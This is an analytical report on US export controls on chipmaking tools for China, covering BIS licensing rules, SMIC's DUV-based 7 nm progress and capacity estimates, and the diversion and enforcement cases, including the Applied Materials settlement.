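During the suspension, BIS has gone back to its older standard, which JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* calls "legally distinct". An unlisted SMIC subsidiary can therefore buy an ordinary tool for a 28 nm fab without a licence, as long as it is a separate company and is not buying on its parent's behalf. Under two of the red flags from December 2024, a supplier must investigate if a new customer shares senior managers or lead engineers with a listed company, or orders a machine that the supplier originally customised for a listed company.

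In September 2026 the United States and China extended their trade truce, the Busan Agreement, to 10 January 2027, and Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) matched the date. The agency's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) is slightly inconsistent about the last day, with "through" 10 January in the summary and "until" 10 January in the line that gives the dates. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS has not withdrawn or revised the rule, which will return unless the agency acts again. A supplier with a delivery due in February should therefore find out now who owns the buyer.

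### The fab and the review policy

Section 744.23 applies to each building separately, except where buildings are joined. If a bridge, tunnel or other link connects a 28 nm building to one that makes advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the two as a single facility unless the supplier or the fab gets a BIS advisory opinion confirming that the 28 nm building does not make advanced chips. This exception makes sense because wafers could pass through the link and be finished next door. A foundry hoping to protect its supplies by moving its advanced line therefore has to give up the convenience of a connected site.

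A toolmaker applying to ship to a Chinese-owned advanced fab can avoid the presumption of denial mainly through paragraph (d)(3)(ii) of section 744.23, the Bureau of Industry and Security's provision on equivalent foreign-made items. The applicant therefore has good reason to describe its foreign competitor's machine in detail.

A tool classified under 3B001 needs a licence even for a 28 nm fab that is not on the Entity List, but officials review the application case by case if no provision in part 744 also requires a licence. This milder policy does not apply if the buyer is on the Entity List or the fab is advanced.

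### Parts, software and servicing

Section 744.23(a)(2)(i) requires a licence for an advanced fab's spare parts as well as its machines. The same requirement applies to every fab of a SMIC company whose Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR, including fabs that make car chips. Neither provision requires a licence for ordinary spare parts for an unlisted 28 nm fab.

Parts for building chipmaking machines come under a different paragraph, section 744.23(a)(4). An exporter needs a licence to send any item on the Commerce Control List to China if it knows that the item will be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment there. This includes parts for many ordinary tools. A temporary general licence, due to expire on 31 December 2026, lets suppliers send some less sensitive items if the Chinese factory is working for a company based in the United States or certain allied countries.

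Some machines need a software key before they will run, or a new key when the old one expires. BIS clarified in December 2024 that a key needs the same permission as the hardware or software it unlocks. If a fab bought a machine without needing a licence and the fab's owner was later added to the Entity List, the supplier may need a licence to renew the key.

Section 744.6 restricts servicing by US citizens at advanced fabs. It also restricts their work on any foreign-made tool in China that matches the main entries on the advanced list, whatever the fab makes. Because employees of American and allied companies are exempt, the restriction mostly affects Americans working for Chinese employers.

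A company that services a machine must also consider how the fab obtained it. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats it as a red flag if the machine required a licence that the fab probably never had, or if someone has since modified the machine for more advanced work. The service company must resolve the red flag before it sends an engineer, because knowingly supporting an unlawful export is also a violation. A fab that obtains a restricted tool through a middleman may therefore struggle to keep it running.

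### Five cases worked through

In the second, third and fourth cases, the etcher is an ordinary American machine classified under 3B991. The 28 nm lines make planar chips in buildings with no link to an advanced fab. The foundries other than SMIC are Chinese-owned and not on the Entity List, and none of the buyers is a military end user.

| Shipment | Outcome | Deciding provision |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanner to SMIC | Licence needed from the United States; presumption of denial | Section 744.11 and SMIC's Entity List entry |
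| Ordinary etcher to a SMIC 28 nm line | Licence needed; case by case under the 2020 wording | Section 744.11 and SMIC's Entity List entry |
| Same etcher to an unlisted 28 nm foundry | No licence | Section 744.23(a)(2) does not apply |
| Same etcher to a foundry's building with a 14 nm line | Licence needed; presumption of denial unless an equivalent is available | Section 744.23(a)(2)(i) and (d) |
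| Japanese etcher to that building | No US licence | Section 734.9(k) does not cover it |

The EUV scanner fails at almost every stage. It falls under 3B001.f.1, so it needs a licence for any fab in China, and SMIC's place on the Entity List adds another requirement. The 2020 wording explicitly mentions EUV technology, which settles whether the machine is uniquely required. In practice, the scanner would come from ASML in the Netherlands. The exemption for allied countries would then leave the tool-list decision to the Dutch government, which has not let ASML ship EUV machines to China.

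In the second case, neither the etcher nor the fab is advanced, but the buyer is SMIC, whose 2020 entry requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR. Under that entry, officials review the application case by case because the etcher also works at older nodes. If the particular SMIC company has since received a different review policy, the new policy applies. The supplier needs a licence under either policy, unless the entry allows the exception for older fabs.

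The supplier can ship the same machine to the unlisted 28 nm foundry without a licence, but only if it knows the foundry's node. If it doesn't, section 744.23(a)(2)(ii) requires a licence, because that provision covers etchers in 3B991. The supplier should also check who owns the foundry. If SMIC held half the shares, the sale would need no licence today but could need one after 10 January.

The foundry with a 14 nm line needs a licence for the etcher even if it plans to use the machine only for 28 nm chips in the same building. If the 28 nm line were in a separate, unconnected building, the outcome would be the same as in the third case. TSMC's 16 nm fab in China would also need a licence, but the application would have a presumption of approval.

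The Japanese etcher needs no US licence, even without Japan's exemption. Section 734.9(k) covers only advanced tools, and this etcher is not one. The Footnote 5 rule doesn't apply because the buyer is not listed. Unless the machine has more than 25 per cent controlled American content or comes under the EAR in some other way, section 744.23 doesn't apply either, even though the fab is plainly advanced. The Japanese seller would still have to comply with Japan's own export controls.

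This outcome also affects the American supplier in the fourth case, because paragraph (d)(3)(ii) moves its application from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the Japanese etcher does the same job. Officials then decide whether to refuse a sale that a Japanese competitor can make right away.

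## What a foundry can make with the tools it can still get

Chinese foundries can still get many ordinary etching and deposition tools, at least for their older lines, and they still have the DUV scanners they bought earlier. The optics of those scanners don't limit a fab to 16/14 nm. A fab can also use them to make 7 nm chips, but with more steps per wafer, more chances of error and lower output.

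### What double and quadruple patterning do to the pitch

At a k₁ of 0.28, the resolution formula (half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture) gives a DUV immersion scanner a minimum half-pitch of 40 nm in one exposure, or a pitch of 80 nm. A well-tuned process can lower k₁ a little, but not below 0.25 for dense lines. That limit corresponds to a pitch of about 71.5 nm, just too coarse for the 70 nm pitch of the wires in TSMC's 16 nm chips.

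Self-aligned double patterning, a form of multi-patterning that turns each printed line into two narrow walls of film, reduces a pitch of 80 nm to 40 nm. A second round, called self-aligned quadruple patterning, reduces it to 20 nm. Arnold of ASML gives the same limits in *EUV Lithography* as half-pitches of 40, 20 and 10 nm.

| Technique with a DUV immersion scanner | Finest pitch | TSMC features that need it |
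|---|---|---|
| One exposure | 80 nm | 28 nm chips: wires (90 nm). 16 nm chips: gates (88 nm) |
| Double patterning | 40 nm | 16 nm chips: wires (70 nm), fins (45 nm). 7 nm chips: gates (57 nm), wires (40 nm) |
| Quadruple patterning | 20 nm | 7 nm chips: fins (30 nm) |

To move from 28 to 16 nm, a fab has to learn double patterning, and to move from 16 to 7 nm it has to add quadruple patterning for the fins. It can use the same scanner at all three nodes. Newer scanners align their patterns better, which is why BIS sorts them by overlay, but overlay improves gradually from model to model, with no jump at any particular node.

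The first pattern can be fairly coarse. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis, concludes from a SMIC chip with fins about 32 nm apart that SMIC printed lines 128 nm apart and then halved the spacing twice. By the formula, even a dry 193 nm scanner, which has no water under its lens and a numerical aperture of about 0.93, could print those lines. However, the walls form loops around the original lines, so the fab must cut them into separate pieces with further exposures, and each cut has to land on the right wall. A fab needs its better scanners mostly for those cuts and for the wires above the transistors.

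### The cost in steps, errors and yield

In 2014 Martin van den Brink, ASML's president and chief technology officer, predicted that a 7 nm chip would need 34 lithography steps with immersion machines or nine with EUV, according to the trade report *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* also reports his warning that some layers would need up to 13 passes through an immersion machine. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* still uses both step counts, but gives 34 as an upper limit.

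The forecast may be too high, because ASML was trying to sell EUV machines at the time and TSMC went on to make its first 7 nm chips without them. The forecast also seems to count only the more demanding layers. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law* reports that a multi-patterning process needs up to twice as many exposures over a whole chip, takes longer to develop and leaves smaller margins for error.

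Each additional pattern also needs its own etching, and often a new film. By one set of estimates, a layer made by double patterning costs about twice as much as a single immersion exposure, a layer made by quadruple patterning about three times as much, and a single EUV exposure four times as much. Quadruple patterning therefore isn't necessarily more expensive than EUV for one layer, before the cost of the cuts.

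Patterning errors are a harder problem. In self-aligned patterning, the spacing of the finished lines depends on the width of the printed lines and the thickness of the film, so a small error in either makes the gaps alternate between wide and narrow. A fab that uses several masks can also misalign them. Semiconductor Engineering quotes David Fried of Coventor, a maker of process-modelling software, describing wires from 15 different masks interacting in one structure. Designers have to allow for the worst combination of errors, which makes even working chips slower.

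Small losses at each patterning step add up. If every step spoiled 1 per cent of the chips, nine steps would leave 91 per cent working and 34 steps would leave 71 per cent. At 2 per cent a step, the figures would be 83 and 50 per cent. Actual loss rates are trade secrets and differ greatly between steps, so these figures only illustrate why the number of steps matters.

Companies with unrestricted access to tools have also struggled. Intel started 14 nm production in 2014 but did not start 10 nm production, which uses quadruple patterning for wires 36 nm apart, until 2019. But TSMC succeeded at 7 nm without EUV, so the lack of EUV can't by itself explain a poor yield at SMIC.

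### How many wafers one scanner supports

A wafer that passes through a scanner ten times uses as much machine time as ten wafers that pass through once. SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law* reports that one NXT:1950i, an older ASML immersion model, processed a record 1.5 million wafers in a year, or 125,000 a month. ASML claims more than 6,000 a day for its latest models, or about 180,000 a month. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* lists that recent model's rated speed as 295 wafers an hour, or about 212,000 a month if the machine never stopped.

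Dividing a scanner's monthly passes by the number of exposures per wafer gives the number of wafers per month it can support. The exposure count for 7 nm is Van den Brink's 34 steps. The counts for 28 and 14 nm in the table are assumptions based on his nine EUV steps as a rough count of the layers that need an advanced scanner, with one immersion exposure per layer at 28 nm and two at 14 nm.

| Node | Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers a month per scanner |
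|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 9 (assumed) | 14,000 to 20,000 |
| 14 nm | 18 (assumed) | 7,000 to 10,000 |
| 7 nm | 34 (forecast in 2014) | 3,700 to 5,300 |

The output figures are ceilings because they are based on a record and a manufacturer's claim. A fab running its scanners at half the record rate would get only about 1,800 wafers a month from each at 7 nm. The comparison between nodes is more useful, and on these counts a fab that moves a scanner from 28 nm to 7 nm work gets roughly a quarter as many wafers from it.

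At 14 nm, SMIC's 2020 FinFET capacity of 15,000 wafers a month requires 270,000 scanner passes a month, which about two scanners can do at the rates in the table. The same scanner time would be enough for about 8,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. SMIC's 14 nm line therefore already had about half the scanner capacity needed for a 7 nm line of the same size, although it would also have needed more etching and deposition tools.

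Making 15,000 wafers a month at 7 nm would take three to five scanners at those rates, or about nine at half the record rate. Making 100,000 a month would take 19 to 28 scanners, or about double that at the slower rate. ASML sold 131 immersion scanners worldwide in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Limits on scanner sales are therefore unlikely to stop a small 7 nm line, which needs only a few, but they can make a very large one hard to equip.

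### The mining chip of 2022

The first physical evidence of SMIC's N+1 process came from a Bitcoin-mining chip. In July 2022, TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology" to make the chip. The most advanced SMIC process TechInsights had seen before was 14 nm.

The laboratory measured the chip's structures, materials and dimensions and found features small enough to count as 7 nm. But in *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, TechInsights' answers to common questions about the find, Abt writes that there is "no way to specifically identify" which tools a foundry used. The claim in ChinaFile that SMIC made the chip with tools designed for 14 nm and above is plausible, since 7 nm features don't require EUV, but it must rest on knowledge from outside the chip analysis, such as what SMIC had been able to buy.

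The headline of a later TechInsights page, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, overstates the evidence. SMIC owned a lot of Western equipment, and the text below the headline mentions only restrictions on "the most advanced" kind. TechInsights also found many similarities to TSMC's 7 nm process, which TechPowerUp's *Chinese SMIC Ships 7 nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Design* (2022) reported as copying. Similar dimensions are consistent with copying, but two foundries working within the same optical limits might also arrive at them independently.

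A mining chip is also an easy test for a new process because it needs little memory. *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* quotes TechInsights as acknowledging that this one probably demonstrated 7 nm logic without the compact memory cells that a full 7 nm process includes. According to the same article, SMIC said it had completed a 7 nm design for Innosilicon in 2020. In *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, Clarke argued that people in the industry had fully expected such a chip.

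### Huawei's phone processor of 2023

In September 2023, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and examined its processor, the Kirin 9000s. The die (the piece of silicon itself) measured 107 square millimetres. Its gate, fin and lower metal pitches were finer than in SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than in 5 nm chips, so TechInsights concluded that the chip was made with a 7 nm process, N+2. It identified SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the die.

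The Kirin 9000s was stronger evidence than the mining chip. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes N+2 as the first 7nm process without EUV from a Chinese foundry to support a full system-on-chip, which combines processor cores, graphics and memory on one die. Huawei was also selling the chip in a flagship phone, so SMIC was making more than laboratory samples. The absence of EUV was again an inference, but a safe one, because ASML had never sold an EUV machine to China.

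N+2 was a little looser than TSMC's 7 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner's later comparisons imply a gate pitch of about 63 nm, against 57 nm at TSMC, and a finest metal pitch of about 40 nm, which is at the limit of double patterning. SMIC seems to have kept these dimensions for some time, since TechInsights found no change in the later Kirin 9020, according to Wccftech.

### The Kirin 9030, 2025 and 2026

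The next change came with the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified its process as N+3, a new, scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* places N+3 between 7 and 5 nm.

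Ahmad and Wagner cut through a Kirin 9030 Pro and imaged the sections with an electron microscope. They did the same with a cheap phone processor made on TSMC's N6, a refined version of its 7 nm process that uses some EUV.

| Dimension | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Fin pitch | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wires | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
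| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

A standard cell is a small block of transistors that designers repeat across a chip. SMIC's process and TSMC's N6 have the same gate pitch, so the 5 per cent difference in density comes entirely from SMIC's shorter cell. SMIC shortened the cell partly by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of the gate, which TSMC does not do in N6. Like TSMC, it also uses only two fins per transistor and narrow gaps between neighbouring cells. A foundry can make such layout changes without a finer scanner, though they make the chip harder to manufacture reliably.

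The pitches and cell heights were measured on only a handful of cuts, and Ahmad and Wagner treat the smallest fin dimensions as approximate. The density is calculated from the areas of two typical cells, weighted 60 to 40, a method named after Intel's Mark Bohr. Quadruple patterning is inferred from the 32.5 nm pitch, which is too fine for double patterning, and from wires that alternate in width between about 21.5 and 24 nm. The team says it can distinguish double from quadruple patterning in its images but cannot determine the wavelength of the light.

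SemiAnalysis is promoting its new laboratory as a competitor to TechInsights, so it has a commercial reason to attract attention. But the two firms broadly agree on how advanced the N+3 process is, which makes their assessment the best-supported finding about SMIC.

SMIC's N+3 has a metal pitch of 32.5 nm, finer than the 36 nm that Ahmad and Wagner report for processors Intel is now shipping on its newest process, 18A. But N+3 is 38 per cent less dense than the densest version of 18A, because density depends on much more than the pitch of one layer of wires. If officials used minimum metal pitch instead of node names, they would rank SMIC's process ahead of Intel's.

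Density is also a poor guide to performance. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Apple's low-power core is 20 per cent faster than the Kirin's main core on integer calculations and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Some of that gap is due to Huawei's core design and some to SMIC's process, and tests of finished phones can't separate the two cleanly.

### Yield and capacity

Laboratories can't measure yield by taking phones apart, because the chips they examine have already passed the manufacturer's tests, so they have published expectations instead. Abt expected SMIC's 7 nm production in 2022 to be "very limited". Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by 3DTested, expects N+3 to face "significant yield challenges" because of its very fine metal pitch. Neither gives a percentage. SMIC's own figure of 15,000 wafers a month is nearly six years old and covers all its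 FinFET processes, including 14 nm. These public sources give no reliable figure for the yield or capacity of N+2 or N+3.

Phone sales don't narrow the range of possible yields much. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, so about 450 of them fit on a 300 mm wafer. If Huawei needed 10 million a year, SMIC would have to process about 2,100 wafers a month at a 90 per cent yield, 3,700 at 50 per cent and 9,300 at 20 per cent. Even 9,300 is within the 15,000 a month that SMIC's FinFET lines could handle in 2020, before allowing for the extra steps at 7 nm. A phone could therefore succeed even if the chip's yield were terrible, especially if the buyer or the Chinese government is willing to pay for the waste.

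Large AI processors are a harder test. If defects fall at random, the share of working chips is roughly

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

If half of SMIC's 140-square-millimetre phone chips worked, the defect density would be about 0.5 per square centimetre. At that density, only about 5 per cent of 600-square-millimetre chips would have no defects. Designers can rescue many of the rest by switching off faulty cores, so the loss would be smaller than that figure implies. But a process good enough for phones may still be very wasteful for the data-centre chips that US officials care about most.

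### What the cut-offs prevent

The cut-offs have not kept SMIC from reaching 7 nm. Less than three years after Commerce listed it, SMIC was making phone processors well below the 10 nm threshold, whether or not it had obtained the additional American tool that Commerce thought it would need.

The node thresholds are only part of the reason SMIC has not obtained an EUV machine. SMIC ordered one in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, has blocked such sales since 2019. The 10 nm threshold came later and reinforced that restriction.

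The effect on output is probably more important. A fab without EUV needs more scanner time, etching and deposition for each advanced wafer. The 16/14 nm rule makes American etching and deposition tools harder to get, and Dutch licensing does the same for the scanners. According to Tom's Hardware, the Dutch rules also bar ASML from improving the overlay of scanners already in China or raising their speed by more than 1 per cent. ASML advertises that owners can upgrade any NXT scanner to its latest technology, so without that restriction a fab could buy an older scanner and have ASML improve it later.

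Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible SMIC N+4 process with about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process. It would need quadruple patterning for at least one more layer of wires, and they expect the step from N+3 to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3. They base the sketch on the dimensions of N+3 rather than on any announced SMIC plan, so it shows what may be feasible but not when it might arrive.

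It is hard to say how much of SMIC's disadvantage the controls caused. SMIC would probably have trailed TSMC without them, because TSMC had more experience and more customers. This limits what can be concluded from Ahmad and Wagner's comparison with N6, which they present as a way to see the effect of export controls. The controls better explain why SMIC uses quadruple patterning for its finest wires where TSMC uses double. The experience SMIC gained this way can also spread to other foundries. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's direction.

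### How much SMIC achieved with tools bought before the rules

The mining chip is the clearest case. TechInsights reported on it about three months before the October 2022 rule, so SMIC must have received the tools to make it under earlier, looser policies. Some may have arrived before the December 2020 listing and others under licences Commerce approved afterwards.

The Kirin 9000s appeared eleven months after the October 2022 rule. A foundry needs years to develop a process, so most of the equipment was probably in place before the rule. The Dutch restrictions came later. Tom's Hardware dates the licence requirement for the NXT:2000i and newer scanners to late 2023, and its extension to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i to September 2024. SMIC could therefore have bought these scanners after American suppliers lost access to its advanced fabs, although from October 2023 US rules also covered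 certain immersion scanners bound for such fabs.

The evidence for N+3 is much weaker. 3DTested says that SMIC used equipment purchased before 2022 and some Chinese tools. That may be largely right, but a teardown of a chip cannot show how old the machines that made it were or who built them. Chinese customers bought an estimated 70 per cent of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, as they stocked up before the Dutch rules tightened. SMIC could have used scanners from that year to make a chip that went on sale in late 2025, whether it bought them for older lines and moved them or obtained them in some other way.

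Old tools also need spare parts and servicing, so SMIC's progress since 2022 doesn't show that the original machines alone would have been enough. Toolmakers' delivery and service records would be better evidence on this than further teardowns, because they show when each machine arrived, where the supplier installed it and which parts it has received since.

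## Finding and punishing diversion from older production lines to advanced ones

Diversion happens when a tool ends up with a different user, or on a different production line, from the one declared at sale. A toolmaker's records show where it first installed a machine, but the machine may later be moved. Ordinary etchers and implanters are the easiest to divert because many of them work at a newer node without changes.

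### How a tool reaches an advanced line

| Route | What the supplier could notice | What an inspector could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a neighbouring building | Delivery to a warehouse; a service call from a different building | An empty space where the tool should be |
| Purchase by an unlisted affiliate or trading company | A buyer with no factory, or one that declines installation; a later service call from a listed company | A buyer that cannot show the tool |
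| Shipment through a third country | A new route that serves only one customer | Shipping papers that name a customer in China |
| Upgrade of the fab after delivery | Orders for extra etching and deposition tools; wafers with fins | Many more exposures per wafer than the declared node needs |

Some of these signs are among BIS's published red flags. The others follow from the way toolmakers install and service their machines.

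A foundry with neighbouring fabs may be able to divert a tool without moving it. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a "wafer bridge" between two SMIC fabs, an enclosed link with an automated overhead track. An advanced fab could use such a track to send its wafers next door for one step and then take them back. An inspector would find every tool at its declared address and would have to examine the wafers or the track's records to detect the diversion. The analysis also describes a simpler method, in which the supplier delivers the tool to a warehouse and the buyer later moves it into any fab it likes.

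Unlisted companies can buy ordinary tools for older fabs while BIS's affiliates rule remains suspended. Patel and colleagues point to Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted company that was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips. The location gives a supplier good reason to ask questions, but it isn't evidence that any tool has gone from Pengjin to PXW.

Sales through distributors are harder to trace. Fisher-Owens, an export-controls lawyer, told Kharon (2026) that American suppliers could until recently require Chinese distributors to name their final customers. He expects less cooperation now that Beijing, in a dispute over oil refineries, has told Chinese businesses to ignore US sanctions.

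A shipment from a third country may be lawful. In October 2024 Patel and colleagues described an etching chamber that Lam could not send to China from its American factories but could sell to an advanced Chinese fab from Malaysia, as long as no US persons took part. BIS tightened the rules for some buyers that December. An inspector therefore learns little from the country on the label without also knowing where the toolmaker started production and where the parts came from.

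A fab can upgrade to more advanced production after its equipment is delivered without anyone moving or concealing anything. US officials suspected advanced production at Hua Hong's supposedly 28/22 nm Fab 6 when they sent the letters of April 2026. Scanner logs could reveal such a change. A wafer needs roughly nine immersion exposures for 28 nm chips and 34 for 7 nm chips, so a fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month at 28 nm makes about 90,000 exposures a month. If it switched a tenth of those wafers to 7 nm, the total would rise by 28 per cent, to about 115,000, with no increase in wafers. These exposure counts are rough, so an inspector would do better to compare the fab's logs with its earlier ones. The inspector would need the fab's permission to see them.

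### US checks inside China

BIS officials can conduct end-use checks, which are visits to a foreign company to verify that it is genuine and is complying with US rules. In China, these checks depend on the Ministry of Commerce, which former BIS officials accuse of obstructing the checks for years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2022) cites reports that the Chinese government persistently refused to schedule visits in time.

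In October 2022 BIS introduced a penalty for delayed checks of companies on its Unverified List, which names those whose compliance it has been unable to confirm. If the host government's lack of cooperation prevents a check within 60 days, BIS moves the company to the Entity List. Chinese companies began contacting US officials to arrange visits, Pan reported in the South China Morning Post.

BIS put 31 Chinese entities on the Unverified List that month, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, according to JD Supra. It moved YMTC to the Entity List on 16 December. BIS's reasons for the 36 additions that day, as summarised by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, included support for China's military and the risk of diversion to Huawei. The summary does not list a missed check, so that may not have been the reason for YMTC's move.

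Cooperation improved. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said in December 2022 that the ministry had become "more forthcoming", but added that he had seen such changes before and did not know how long this one would last. By January 2024, BIS had completed more than 130 checks in China under the new policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

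That is eight or nine checks a month across all American exports to China. BIS approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers alone in less than six months spanning 2020 and 2021. Worldwide, BIS completed more than 1,500 checks in 2023, so China accounted for less than a tenth.

Staffing is one reason for the small numbers. BIS had only nine export control officers overseas in March 2022, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023) reports that BIS later hired two more, for Finland and Taiwan. Majority staff of the Senate's investigations subcommittee concluded in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) that BIS lacked the money for enough checks and still relied on core computer systems from 2006. Their inquiry focused on chips in Russian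 weapons, but the same agency and budget cover chipmaking tools in China.

More inspectors would not solve every problem. The 60-day rule gives an unlisted trading company a strong reason to accept a visit, but it is no threat to SMIC, which is already on the Entity List. A fab also knows the date of a scheduled visit in advance, and the visit shows only where a tool is that day.

### The Applied Materials case

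The largest penalty over tools for SMIC came from an investigation of an American seller, Applied Materials, which admitted to 56 violations in a February 2026 settlement with BIS. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) covers 54 completed shipments and two attempted ones between 8 November 2020 and 18 July 2022. The company sent, or tried to send, ion-implantation equipment worth about $126 million to a SMIC company through South Korea without the required licence. The completed shipments made up $118 million of that total.

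Applied had previously built the equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to SMIC. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions on some customers, its trade staff began planning a process they called "dual-build". When SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester partly built the machine's modules. The company then sent these to its South Korean subsidiary with nearly all the parts needed to finish them. Workers there completed and tested most of the modules, although one type was only stored. The subsidiary shipped the equipment to China, where it was joined to an enclosure and an automation unit from Singapore.

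Applied made its last unlicensed direct shipment on 21 September 2020, four days before BIS sent its is-informed letter about SMIC. The day after the letter, a manager told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive" on Korea. The first completed shipment through Korea left in March 2021.

The company's trade staff believed that the work in Korea turned the equipment into a foreign product. They relied on "substantial transformation", a customs concept, and gave great weight to the hours of labour in Korea. If the equipment was foreign-made, and neither its American content nor the foreign direct product rules brought it under the EAR, Applied did not need a licence. They wrote a checklist to apply this test. The company's system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and employees overrode the block when a shipment met the checklist's criteria.

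BIS rejected the argument because the EAR do not use substantial transformation to decide where an item comes from. Applied had started production in the United States to fill SMIC's order and had sent nearly all the remaining parts from there, so the equipment was still American when it left Korea. The 25 per cent threshold for American content was irrelevant because it applies only to foreign-made items. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) advises exporters that assembly in a third country will not by itself take a tool outside the EAR. However, BIS's reasoning depends on how little of the equipment came from outside the United States, so it does not extend to everything made in foreign factories.

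Applied was also seeking licences to ship directly from Gloucester, and it feared losing SMIC's business while it waited. Its sales to SMIC were more than $1 billion a year, including $112 million to $150 million from implanters. Managers believed that foreign competitors could quickly supply most of what SMIC bought from Applied, which supports Commerce's old worry about losing sales to allies' toolmakers. But SMIC also told Applied that its implanters were the bottleneck in expanding a Beijing subsidiary, so they may have been harder to replace than the managers believed.

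The penalty was $252,500,300, twice the value of the equipment and the maximum the law allows. BIS (2026) called it the second-highest it had ever imposed and said that the employees and executives responsible had left the company. Applied must also:

- complete two internal audits of its exports of chipmaking equipment to China, covering 2026 and 2027, and send BIS the results by July of the following year;
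- continue its export-control training and its anonymous hotline for employees;
- pay on time and complete the audits, or face a three-year ban on exporting, which BIS has suspended on those conditions.

The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own inquiries without action, according to Arnold & Porter.

The fine was about 1 per cent of Applied's revenue in its 2022 financial year, but it equalled roughly two years of its implanter sales to SMIC. A company considering a similar scheme would have good reason to hesitate. But the settlement came more than three and a half years after the last completed shipment, and it does not require Applied to recover or disable the machines.

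The case offers little evidence about the node-based denial policy. The implanters were ordinary equipment under ECCN 3B991, and before September 2020 Applied had shipped most such tools to SMIC without a licence. Its violation was shipping without a licence after BIS began requiring one. The attempted shipment in November 2020 came before there was any node threshold. After BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December, its published policy was to review applications case by case for an implanter that also worked at older nodes.

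BIS gives no node for any of the fabs. Of the 56 shipments and attempts, 30 were for SMIC's northern subsidiary in Beijing, 11 for Shenzhen, five for Tianjin, and one each for two other companies in Beijing and Shanghai. The remaining eight were for Semiconductor Manufacturing South China, which runs SMIC's FinFET fab in Shanghai. Some of the implanters may therefore have helped make advanced chips, but shipping them without a license to a SMIC line that makes car chips would have been the same violation.

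BIS built much of its account from Applied's internal emails and documents, which it could obtain because Applied is an American company. But if a foundry moves a tool between two of its own buildings, the comparable records are in China.

Smaller cases in 2026 also involved goods under light controls. Kharon reports that BIS fined the German company Exyte $1.5 million over transfers within China from local distributors to SMIC, which Exyte's Chinese subsidiary had not realised could need a licence. Coastal PVA, a Californian maker of brushes used in chipmaking, settled for more than $1.5 million over sales to two SMIC companies in Beijing, mostly through distributors. The brushes were EAR99, the designation for items subject to the EAR but not on the control list. Coastal had no formal export compliance procedures, and an executive told BIS that the company hadn't known it needed a licence.

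### The two suppliers listed in September 2025

BIS cannot easily fine a Chinese trading company that has no business in the United States, but it can cut off the company's American supplies. On 12 September 2025 it added GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology (Shanghai) to the Entity List. BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses them of acquiring American chipmaking equipment for two SMIC companies in Beijing without the necessary licence. Exporters now need a licence to send either supplier any item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial.

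One of the two SMIC companies was the northern subsidiary that Applied intended to receive 30 of its implanters. BIS had therefore accused separate suppliers of serving the same buyer by different routes.

The listing is official evidence that trading companies have supplied SMIC, but outsiders cannot check it because BIS did not publish the type or number of tools, the dates or the node of the fabs. The End-User Review Committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company meets the criteria, a lower standard than a conviction requires. Neither supplier had commented publicly by 15 September (zhangxinyue, 2025, *U.S. Adds Two Chinese Firms to Export Control List*), and China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls.

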